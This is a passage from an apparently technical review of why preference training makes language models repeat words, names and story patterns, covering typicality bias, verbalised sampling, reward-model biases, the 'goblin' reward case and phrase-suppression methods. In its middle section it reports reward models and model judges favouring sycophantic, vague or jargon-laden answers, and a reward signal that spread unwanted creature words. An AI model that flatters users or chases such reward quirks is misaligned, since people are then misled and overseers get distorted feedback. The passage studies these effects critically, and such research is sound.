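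An α of 0.57 would contradict the data if it were applied to the log probability of the whole response. Two responses one standard deviation apart differ by about 0.6 in average log probability per token, or about 60 over 100 tokens. Raters would then favour the more typical response by about 10^15 to 1, but the measured odds are 1.42 to 1.

Typicality bias can still have a large effect on long responses, where it acts like any other mild preference that training amplifies. Suppose that a reference model writes clichéd and original stories equally often, and that the clichéd ones are more typical by one standard deviation per token. Raters then favour a clichéd story by 1.42 to 1, and by the odds formula the target at β = 0.1 favours clichéd stories by 33 to 1. The bias could therefore make nearly every story clichéd, although the stories could still differ from one another.

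The sharper formula might apply to short answers, such as a name or a number. But the estimate of α comes from raters judging whole responses to ordinary requests, and nobody has shown that it holds for choices between single words.

### Verbalised sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalised sampling, a way around the narrowing that requires no training. The prompt asks for several responses at once, each with a stated probability. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then choose one at random according to those probabilities.

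To see why this might work, imagine a model that has collapsed so completely that it always gives its most probable completion:

- Asked for one joke, it returns the same joke every time.
- Asked for five jokes, it returns the same list every time, but a random choice from that list gives each joke a one-in-five chance.
- Asked for five jokes with probabilities, it again returns one fixed list, but the stated probabilities can make common jokes more likely than rare ones.

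Zhang and colleagues prove that the last kind of prompt can reproduce the reference distribution, in the sense that a suitable list of answers and probabilities exists. They do not prove that a model will write that list, and they note that the result is only as accurate as the stated probabilities. In one check, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the 50 US states. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of the state names in RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset. Direct requests for a state mostly produced a few names, such as California and Texas.

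In creative writing, verbalised sampling raised an embedding-based measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting. When the researchers asked directly for a joke about cars, all five responses were the same joke, about a car that gets a flat tyre from a fork in the road. Verbalised sampling gave five different jokes. They also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

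| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Almost all of the gain in diversity for jokes came from asking for a list, while asking for probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in the larger models.

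*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of the probabilities. It tests simple questions with many correct answers and measures the share of those answers that a model covers. The table gives the coverage when models could produce up to 100 answers. The instruction went either in the user's prompt or in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model:

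| Model and position of the instruction | Request for all answers | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, user's prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

Moving the instruction to the user's prompt helped in all four comparisons, while asking for probabilities helped in three and hurt in the other. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* concludes that verbalised sampling does about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse.

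### What the recovered variety implies about the cause

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at each training stage of Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalised sampling, it stayed around 30% throughout.

The DPO model can still write varied poems when someone asks for several at once, because training made the alternatives unlikely as answers to a direct request but did not remove them from the model.

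Asking for five answers may recover improbable ones, but it reveals little about why they became improbable. A low β, updates that favour common samples and the squeezing effect could each narrow the answers to direct requests, and asking for five would get around the narrowing in every case. The five answers also aren't independent draws, because the model conditions each one on those before it and can avoid repeating them.

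The scores by stage also limit how much typicality bias can explain. SFT removed 24.6 points of diversity and DPO removed 10, although each stage cut the score roughly in half. SFT does not compare responses, so a bias in preference labels cannot directly cause the larger loss. It could account for some of the loss during DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but they did not test that claim directly by training a model on labels with the bias removed.

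### "Delve" and other overused words

Scientific abstracts provided early evidence that ChatGPT overuses particular words. Between 2020 and 2024, the rate of "delves" in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spread without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human authors. These words were much rarer in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so pretraining data was an unlikely source. Juzek and Ward also found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, which counts against some commentators' suggestion that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English.

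They then asked 201 people in India to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). In half of the pairs, one version used "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

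The experiment could not have detected a small preference. After exclusions, only 607 relevant ratings remained, so the standard error was about 2 percentage points. ChatGPT also had to insert the words into abstracts where they did not always fit, which may have made those versions worse. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to distrust "delve" from public discussion of AI writing. The raters whose labels shaped ChatGPT-3.5 would not have had that reason to avoid it.

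### A larger test of word preferences

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved on this design. They first looked for words that a model uses more after post-training. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2-3B Base and its post-trained version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, and had each model continue the text. Each model produced more than two million words.

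"Nuanced" had the largest percentage increase, 8,342%, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The percentages are imprecise for the rarest words, because 0.6 per million in a text of this size is only one or two occurrences. "Radar" rose by 2,590% because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model kept using the word. But the general pattern also holds when Instruct is compared with human writing. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its output than in the human-written second halves.

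Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, rather than forcing words into an abstract. They discarded versions of the wrong length and any that contained one of 21 notorious words, including "delve". They scored each remaining version by adding up the percentage increases of the words in it and dividing by 1,000. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept 30 pairs with large differences. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring versions 1.7, and their average lengths were almost equal.

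The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in South-East Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After removing people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast, they had 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair. Participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time (chi-square test against an even split, p < 0.01).

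If real preference labels had the same lean, the odds formula would turn it into odds of 2.6 to 1 at β = 0.1. A preference too slight for any single rater to notice could therefore visibly change a model's vocabulary.

### Problems with the word-preference result

The chi-square test treats every rating as independent, but each participant rated up to 20 pairs, and some pairs differ in ways that sway most participants in the same direction. Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs. The model's estimate of the preference for high-scoring versions was 0.524 (z = 33.2), which they present as confirmation.

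A z statistic is the distance between an estimate and the value being tested, divided by the standard error. Dividing 0.524 by the z statistic of 33.2 gives a standard error of 0.016, so the test appears to be whether the preference differs from zero. The relevant comparison is with 0.5, and 0.524 is only about 1.5 standard errors above that, for a p-value of about 0.13. If 33.2 were already the distance from 0.5, the standard error would have to be 0.0007, but even 4,039 fully independent ratings would give a standard error about ten times larger.

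On the mixed model's figures, then, the experiment leans in the predicted direction but is compatible with no preference at all.

The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, and 54.5% of the time when it did not. They therefore tended to reject versions containing the word that had increased most in the model's output. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants, as "delve" may have done. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated with a new sample. If a new sample gives the same result, either the people who labelled Llama's training data had different tastes from these participants, or something other than a preference for the word made it common.

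SFT is one possible cause of the overused words. Llama Instruct differs from Llama Base in SFT, safety training and preparation for using software tools, as well as in preference training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse of words. But if "nuanced" is common in the SFT examples, it will become common in the output, and comparing Base with Instruct cannot separate that from the effect of preferences.

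The high-scoring versions may also have contained sentence patterns that participants liked, although Juzek and Ward saw no clear sign of this when they read through the pairs. They also removed the participants who rushed most, which may have hidden part of the effect, since one of their explanations is that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality.

### When reward models exaggerate the labels

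In RLHF, a habit can also come from errors in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

For each feature, the study used 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, increasing that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions showed the effects of being rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

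On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Across all the features, people mildly disliked a feature's presence on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while the reward model tended to score responses with the feature higher (a correlation of +0.36).

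Some of this may come from the training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one of the two responses had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of the controlled pairs, and people chose it about as often. The preferences themselves therefore favour lists, and a model that uses lists everywhere has learned what the raters wanted in each comparison. By contrast, people turned against jargon when it was the only difference between the two versions. Raters probably favoured technical terms in the training pairs because the terms often came with expert knowledge. A reward model that learns to reward the terms themselves will encourage jargon that adds nothing.

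Some of the disagreement may arise because different groups of people made the judgements. The judges of the controlled pairs for jargon, structure, length and sycophancy lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the people who labelled the training data may have had other tastes. Zhang and colleagues report that Skywork also mixes human labels with labels from models, which could add to the disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges had strong biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

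### Correcting the reward model with new pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove these biases by adding counterfactual pairs to the training data. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They kept the original label, so the response without the feature was still marked as better. A reward model trained on such pairs learns not to score a worse answer higher because it contains jargon.

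Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The effect varied a great deal between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two increases are overcorrections. Before the extra training, the reward models favoured lists about as much as people did, and favoured sycophantic answers less. In every new pair, the response with the added feature was the worse one, so training on these pairs led the reward models to penalise the feature when they should have ignored it. Adding some pairs in which the better response has the feature might prevent this.

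The improvements for jargon and vagueness show that how strongly a reward model favours a feature can depend heavily on the pairs it learns from. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so it is unknown how much less jargon a language model trained with them would write. For lists, better agreement with the raters would not reduce repetition, because the raters preferred the lists.

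## When a phrase becomes more common than in the training data

Preference training makes a rewarded phrase more common than it was in the reference model's answers, and the target formula gives the size of the increase. People who complain about "delve" or "Elara" are usually comparing the model's output with human writing or with its training data instead. These comparisons can give very different results for the same phrase.

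### Choosing a baseline

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A high rate alone doesn't meet that definition, because technical writing has to repeat its terms. The review therefore asks whether a word is over-represented relative to text of the same genre. Four baselines help in looking for the cause of a habit:

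- Human text of the same genre shows whether readers are likely to find the phrase overused.
- Pretraining text shows whether a base model could have learned to use it that often.
- SFT examples show whether imitation during post-training would be enough.
- Preferred responses to similar prompts show how common the phrase was in the text that preference training pushed the model towards.

The choice matters a great deal for Elara. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, counted the name in stories by a small Olmo 3 reasoning model, where it made up 6,626 of every million words, and in several bodies of text:

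| Comparison text | Elara per million words | Amplification ratio for Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 0.0 | too large to calculate |
| Amateur stories on Reddit | 0.03 | about 200,000 |
| Fiction in Olmo's pretraining data | 1.2 | about 5,500 |
| Fiction in Olmo's post-training data | 108 | 61 |

The Reddit rate comes from six occurrences in 272,600 stories, and dividing by such a small rate produces a huge and unstable ratio. The same caution applies to the largest ratio in *Antislop*, where Elara is 85,513 times as frequent in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. Among the other patterns, "heart hammered ribs" (counted after removing common words) was 1,192 times as frequent as in human text, and the construction "It's not X, it's Y" was 6.3 times as frequent in some models.

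Rates per million words also depend on how many times a name is repeated within a story. In the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four models, Mara occurs 5,200 times per million words and Elias only 2,428 times. But Elias appears in 26.5% of the stories, more than Mara's 16.7%. When a story uses Mara, the name appears about 20 times on average, compared with about 6 times for Elias. The share of stories is therefore the better measure of how often a model picks a name.

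### Sentence patterns from pretraining

Some repeated patterns are already common in pretraining text. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) looked for repeated grammar instead of repeated words. It labelled each word with its part of speech and called any frequently recurring sequence of labels a template. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template, although they share only the word "a".

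Shaib and colleagues found that 75% of OLMo-7B Instruct's six-word templates were among the most common sequences in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The model had learned the templates by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining.

They also had models summarise film reviews, and compared the results with summaries by people:

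| Writer | Summaries with a six-word template | Templates per word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 0.040 |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.6% | 0.043 |
| Alpaca-7B | 92.4% | 0.070 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% | 0.151 |

Nearly every model summary contained a template, but part of the difference from human summaries comes from length. Per word, OLMo-7B used templates about as often as people did, while Llama-3-70B used them almost four times as often. Models can write this way without preference training. Alpaca and Mistral had only instruction tuning, and Alpaca used templates more often per word than OLMo-7B.

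The 2024 study's 75% figure measures whether templates were common in pretraining text, not whether the model used them more often than that text did. Still, pretraining text is a plausible source of the repeated constructions. The name Elara is harder to explain this way because it was rare in pretraining text.

### The odds formula for a phrase

Suppose that the reward of a response is s(y), plus a fixed gain g if the response contains a particular phrase. Adding up the target probabilities of all the responses with the phrase, and of all those without it, gives

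target odds of the phrase = reference odds × exp(g/β) × M

M is the average of exp(s/β) over the reference model's responses with the phrase, divided by the same average over its responses without the phrase. If the two groups are otherwise equally good, M is 1. The gain then multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(g/β) for every prompt where the gain applies.

For illustration, take the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward measured for abstracts with many overused words, and suppose that raters have a preference of this size for a single phrase. The gain is the logarithm of 52.4/47.6, or 0.096. If the reference model uses the phrase in 0.1% of its responses, the target rates are:

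| β | Odds multiplied by | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.26% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 0.68% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 11% |
| 0.01 | about 14,900 | 94% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. Few readers would notice the change at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 the phrase would appear in nearly every response.

The same gain also makes phrases repeat across prompts. Suppose a phrase starts in 1% of eulogies and 0.01% of product descriptions. At β = 0.02, it ends up in 55% of the eulogies and 1.2% of the product descriptions.

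The amplification ratio is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a preference. At β = 0.02 and with equally strong rater preferences, a phrase that starts at 0.1% becomes 109 times as common, while one that starts at 20% rises to 97%, less than five times its original rate. Ranking phrases by amplification ratio tends to pick out those that were rare to begin with.

A phrase can also become more common even if it adds no reward itself. If g is zero but the responses that contain the phrase are better for other reasons, M is greater than 1. This can happen with jargon that accompanies expert knowledge. In the illustration, however, the phrase's gain disappears if the responses containing it are otherwise 0.096 points worse.

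### Amplification by sharpening

Sharpening can amplify a phrase even when every response has the same quality and raters have no opinion about the phrase. For example, a model might write lighthouse stories 4% of the time and each of 96 other types of story 1% of the time. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the share of lighthouse stories to 64/160, or 40%, and lowers each other type to about 0.6%.

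Raising the probabilities to the fourth power would give 73%, and raising them to the fifth would give 91%. Typicality bias could have this effect, as could anything else in training that sharpens the distribution. Words typical of the lighthouse stories, such as "keeper", would also become more common.

The result depends on what the model is choosing between. If the 4% consisted of four distinct types of lighthouse story at 1% each, all 100 types would be equally likely and sharpening would change nothing. Names are especially susceptible to sharpening because a model picks a name once in a story and then keeps using it. A name can be the most likely choice with a probability of only a few per cent if the remaining probability is spread over hundreds of alternatives.

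### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno's study is the most detailed attempt to trace a repeated story pattern back to training data. They gave four models five very short requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each. They then extracted the names, professions and settings and selected a core of 11 words that were especially common across the stories:

- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
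- the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor
- the setting lighthouse

At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The researchers chose the words because they were common in model output, so the words were bound to be somewhat more common there than in other texts. The same method would find favourite words in any author's work. But selection alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, since the name Elias was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels.

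Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between models in how often they used the core words overall. The individual words varied enormously, as these rates per million words show:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo | Olmo's post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 53 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 22 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 108 |
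| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 10 |
| Conductor | 113 | 12 | 159 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

The paper compares the average rate of Elias across all four models, 2,428 per million, with the rate of 52.7 in Olmo's post-training stories, which gives a ratio of 46. But Gemini accounts for most of that average, and its training data are not public. Olmo's own rate for Elias is 17 times the rate in the stories it trained on. Training did not amplify the core words uniformly. The ratio is 61 for Elara, 194 for "lighthouse" and only 4 for Mara, and "conductor" appears about an eighth as often in Olmo's output as in its training stories.

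Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo's post-training data, of which 3,053, or about 4%, contained a core word. (Their counts by stage add up to slightly fewer.)

| Training stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

They conclude that a small number of stories, combined with powerful training methods, can have a disproportionate influence on what a model writes. The rising share across the three stages fits this conclusion, but each stage used different prompts and sources, which could also explain the rise. In one source of prompts with several constraints, 20.4% of the stories contained a core word, compared with 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

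The figure for reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret. At that stage, a model learns from responses it writes during training, so a story stored in the dataset didn't necessarily earn a reward.

### Other explanations for the lighthouse stories

The largest gap in the argument is the mismatch between the baseline and the prompts. Hamilton and Mimno asked for a story with no further details, whereas many of the post-training stories were fan fiction about existing characters. A story about a character from a Japanese cartoon is unlikely to include the name Elias. The paper does not give the relevant figure, which is the share of core words in training stories that answered a bare request.

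That share could be much higher than 4%. In the extreme case, all 3,053 core stories answered bare requests and only about 400 other stories did. A model that copied its training data perfectly would then use a core word in 88% of its answers to bare requests, without any amplification. This extreme is unlikely, particularly since the stories with several constraints also had a high share. But the core stories were most concentrated among generic fiction, which is probably closer to what a bare request produces.

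For the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted response in each pair, so the 8.0% figure does not show whether the labels favoured the core words. If 4% of the rejected responses also contained a core word, and the words occurred independently in the two responses, the pairs in which only one response had a core word would favour that response by about 2 to 1. At 12%, such pairs would favour the response without one by about 3 to 2. DPO would push the model towards the core words in the first case and away from them in the second, although the accepted responses would be identical.

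The researchers also did not retrain the model without the core stories, so they could not test whether those stories caused the habit. Sharpening could explain the habit without any preference for Elias. It would also explain why the most common name differs between models, since small differences in their starting distributions would determine which name came to dominate.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, leaving the lighthouse stories as a safe option. They leave this idea for future work. Avoiding other stories could increase the share of lighthouse stories. If core stories started at 4% and the model stopped writing 80% of everything else, their share would rise to about 17%. To reach 88%, the model would have to stop writing more than 99% of the other stories. Avoidance could therefore contribute, but it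 probably couldn't produce the full increase without sharpening or a preference.

### A reward for goblins

In one other case, OpenAI examined its own reward signals. Its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

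ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it. The instruction to be playful probably accounts for part of that difference.

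OpenAI then compared responses to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is better evidence of a cause than the counts of lighthouse stories, because it links the repeated words to a reward that favoured responses containing them.

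The comparison does not show that the words themselves earned the reward, because responses that mention goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. OpenAI's summary is consistent with this, since it describes a reward for playful style and a verbal habit that appeared in some of the rewarded examples. Scoring the same responses again with only "goblin" replaced by an ordinary word would distinguish between the two explanations.

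OpenAI says that metaphors with creatures received particularly high rewards, but it did not publish the size of those rewards, the penalty strength or the absolute rates of the words. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether a strong reward or an amplified weak one made the words more common. In the phrase formula at β = 0.1, a preference of only 52.5 to 47.5 would raise the rate of a rare word by 175%. A much larger reward with a stronger penalty could produce the same increase.

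### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. But as the creature words became more common with the instruction, their frequency also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The target formula cannot explain this, because a reward under one instruction leaves the target for every other prompt unchanged.

The likely explanation is that the same weights produce all the responses. If training raises the logit of "goblin" by the same amount in every context, the odds of the word increase by the same factor everywhere. A rare word's probability then rises by about the same factor with and without the Nerdy instruction, even if the absolute rise is far smaller without it. OpenAI's figures fit this account, but the company did not report testing how the change worked inside the model.

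OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning contained creature words, and the company reused model-written responses as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The model had the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

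If a model learns to imitate a fair sample of its own answers perfectly, the rate of each word stays the same on average. The rate can rise if developers select the examples with a reward that favours the word, or if they mix examples from different settings. For example, if they pooled Nerdy and ordinary answers in the same proportions as ChatGPT's traffic and removed the instructions, the pooled answers would mention goblins about three times as often as the ordinary answers did.

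*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) supports this distinction. It found that repeatedly training models on their predecessors' outputs with SFT rarely strengthened a trait. Continual DPO, in which each round continues training the previous round's model, reliably strengthened traits. When each round started from a fresh model, traits persisted or faded. Reusing outputs could therefore have carried the goblins into a new model, but a continuing reward is a more likely cause of any further increase.

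GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused examples, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause and may have been exposed to both.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. That personality had accounted for two thirds of the mentions, so the drop is weak evidence that the model itself had changed. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. It has not published results that separate the effects of these two changes.

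According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

### Removing phrases from a finished model

The simplest way to suppress repeated phrases is to ban the first token of each one, but this also blocks unrelated words. Banning "catatonic", for instance, could block every word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 banned patterns, this method made Gemma 3 12B's writing nearly incoherent.

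*Antislop* provides a more selective sampler. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The ban can be partial, so that a phrase is still allowed when the context strongly favours it. If someone requests an essay on tapestries, "tapestry" may have a 99% probability and the next candidate 0.05%. Dividing the probability of "tapestry" by 100 still leaves it well ahead, so the sampler allows the word. At full strength, the sampler removed all 8,000 patterns without lowering the measured quality of the writing, but it made generation 69% to 96% slower.

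The researchers also trained phrases out of the model, using pairs of single tokens. Where the model was about to write "Elara", for example, the first token of that name was the rejected option and other plausible names were the preferred ones. They compared DPO with their own method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). FTPO stops pushing once the alternatives lead by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the logits of unrelated tokens. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, with language models judging the quality:

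| Training and number of banned patterns | Reduction in banned patterns | Word variety | Writing quality | Long-story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 101 | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 95 | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 91 | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 74 | 54.6 | 26.9 |

In the largest test, DPO cut the model's word variety by a quarter, even though the training was meant to reduce repetition. DPO and FTPO trained on the same preference pairs, so most of the damage must come from how DPO used them. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because FTPO learns from several alternatives at once and DPO from only one. Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 1 reduced the damage but also weakened the suppression.

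Another test suggests that the problem is pushing token probabilities down too far. When the researchers effectively removed FTPO's margin, the method suppressed 98% of the banned patterns, but the writing score fell from 68 to 20. This fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already improbable token distorts the rest of the distribution.

### New names in place of banned ones

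When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, other names, such as Hemlock, became common. They measured this displacement by splitting the probability of a match into a part due to names that were common before the ban and a part due to all other names. On average across 19 models, the ban cut the first part from 7.0% to 0.2% and raised the second from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

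They call this the balloon effect and say the new names are just as concentrated as the old ones. Their averages show a weaker effect. The total probability of a match fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, so the ban removed most of the repetition and displaced some of it.

Part of the displacement follows from arithmetic. If the banned names had belonged to 56% of the characters, and the model redistributed that share among the other names in proportion to how common they already were, each of those names would become 2.3 times as common. Matches among them would become about five times as likely, which is roughly the observed increase.

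The models fell back on their other usual names, but they also used fewer names found in official records. The share of English characters with such a name fell from 52% to 20%, and the German share from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters until it received the list of banned names. It then called 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its probability of a match rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

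Asking the model in general terms to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect, but having it generate more options worked much better. In a method called speculative naming, the model first writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names by verbalised sampling. Even in its simplest form, this method cut the chance of a match by 89%, without any list of banned names.

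Some favourites remained common even after this. In one run with Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara was the most common name throughout 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. It lost that position when a running count of the names already used was added, with a penalty for the common ones. The penalty has to respond to new favourites as they appear, so a fixed list is not enough.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues report the same problem in a Gemma model trained with FTPO, which avoided its listed names but used other names more often. When they also used the prompt to ban the model's 20 most frequent names, Fitzwilliam became its most common name, appearing 51 times. The training halved the repetition of sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish opening unchanged.

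## Telling the optimiser's effect from the content of the preferences

Hamilton and Mimno could not tell whether the preference labels had favoured Elias, and OpenAI did not publish how strongly its reward had favoured goblins. Both cases lack a prediction of how common the word would have been if training had followed its objective exactly. Researchers could compare such a prediction with the model's real output and look for the cause of any difference.

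### Splitting the change into three parts

Taking the logarithm of the odds formula for a phrase gives a sum:

log odds after training = log odds in the reference model + g/β + remainder

Here g is again the reward gap that the phrase itself creates. The reference model's log odds come from pretraining and SFT. The term g/β is the preference's contribution at the exact optimum, where raters determine g and the developer sets β. The remainder includes the effects of the training process.

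Suppose that after SFT a model uses "a quiet testament to" in 1% of its answers. Raters prefer the phrase 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1, and β is also 0.1. After preference training, the phrase appears in 10% of answers.

| | Share of answers | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | −4.6 |
| Predicted from g/β | 2.7% | −3.6 |
| Observed | 10% | −2.2 |

The preference accounts for 1.0 of the 2.4-point rise in log odds. The remaining 1.4 multiplies the odds by about four.

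A small error in g could produce that factor, so we can't yet attribute it to the training process. If the raters' true split were 56 to 44, the gap would be 0.24 and there would be no remainder. An experiment with 600 independent ratings has a standard error of about two percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 52.5% from 56%. About 2,500 ratings would reduce that to one point. The remainder would also include any other advantage of the answers that contain the phrase.

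The remainder can also be negative. If the phrase had reached only 2%, the most likely explanation would be that training stopped before it reached the target.

### When the reward gap varies between prompts

The calculation used a single gap for all prompts. Suppose instead that raters like the phrase in a tenth of prompts, such as those asking for eulogies and toasts, where the gap is 1, and are indifferent to it in the rest. The average gap is still 0.1. At β = 0.1, the target distribution raises the phrase from 1% to 99.6% of answers to the eulogy and toast prompts and leaves it at 1% elsewhere, so it appears in 10.9% of answers overall. Someone who used the average gap would predict 2.7% and wrongly conclude that the training process had raised the odds to more than four times what the preferences implied, even though training had matched its objective exactly.

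The error arises because the average of an exponential exceeds the exponential of the average whenever the values vary. In this example exp(g/β) is about 22,000 on a tenth of the prompts and 1 on the rest, so it averages about 2,200, while the exponential of the average g/β is only 2.7. The overall rate is only 10.9% because a phrase can't appear in more than 100% of the answers to a eulogy prompt.

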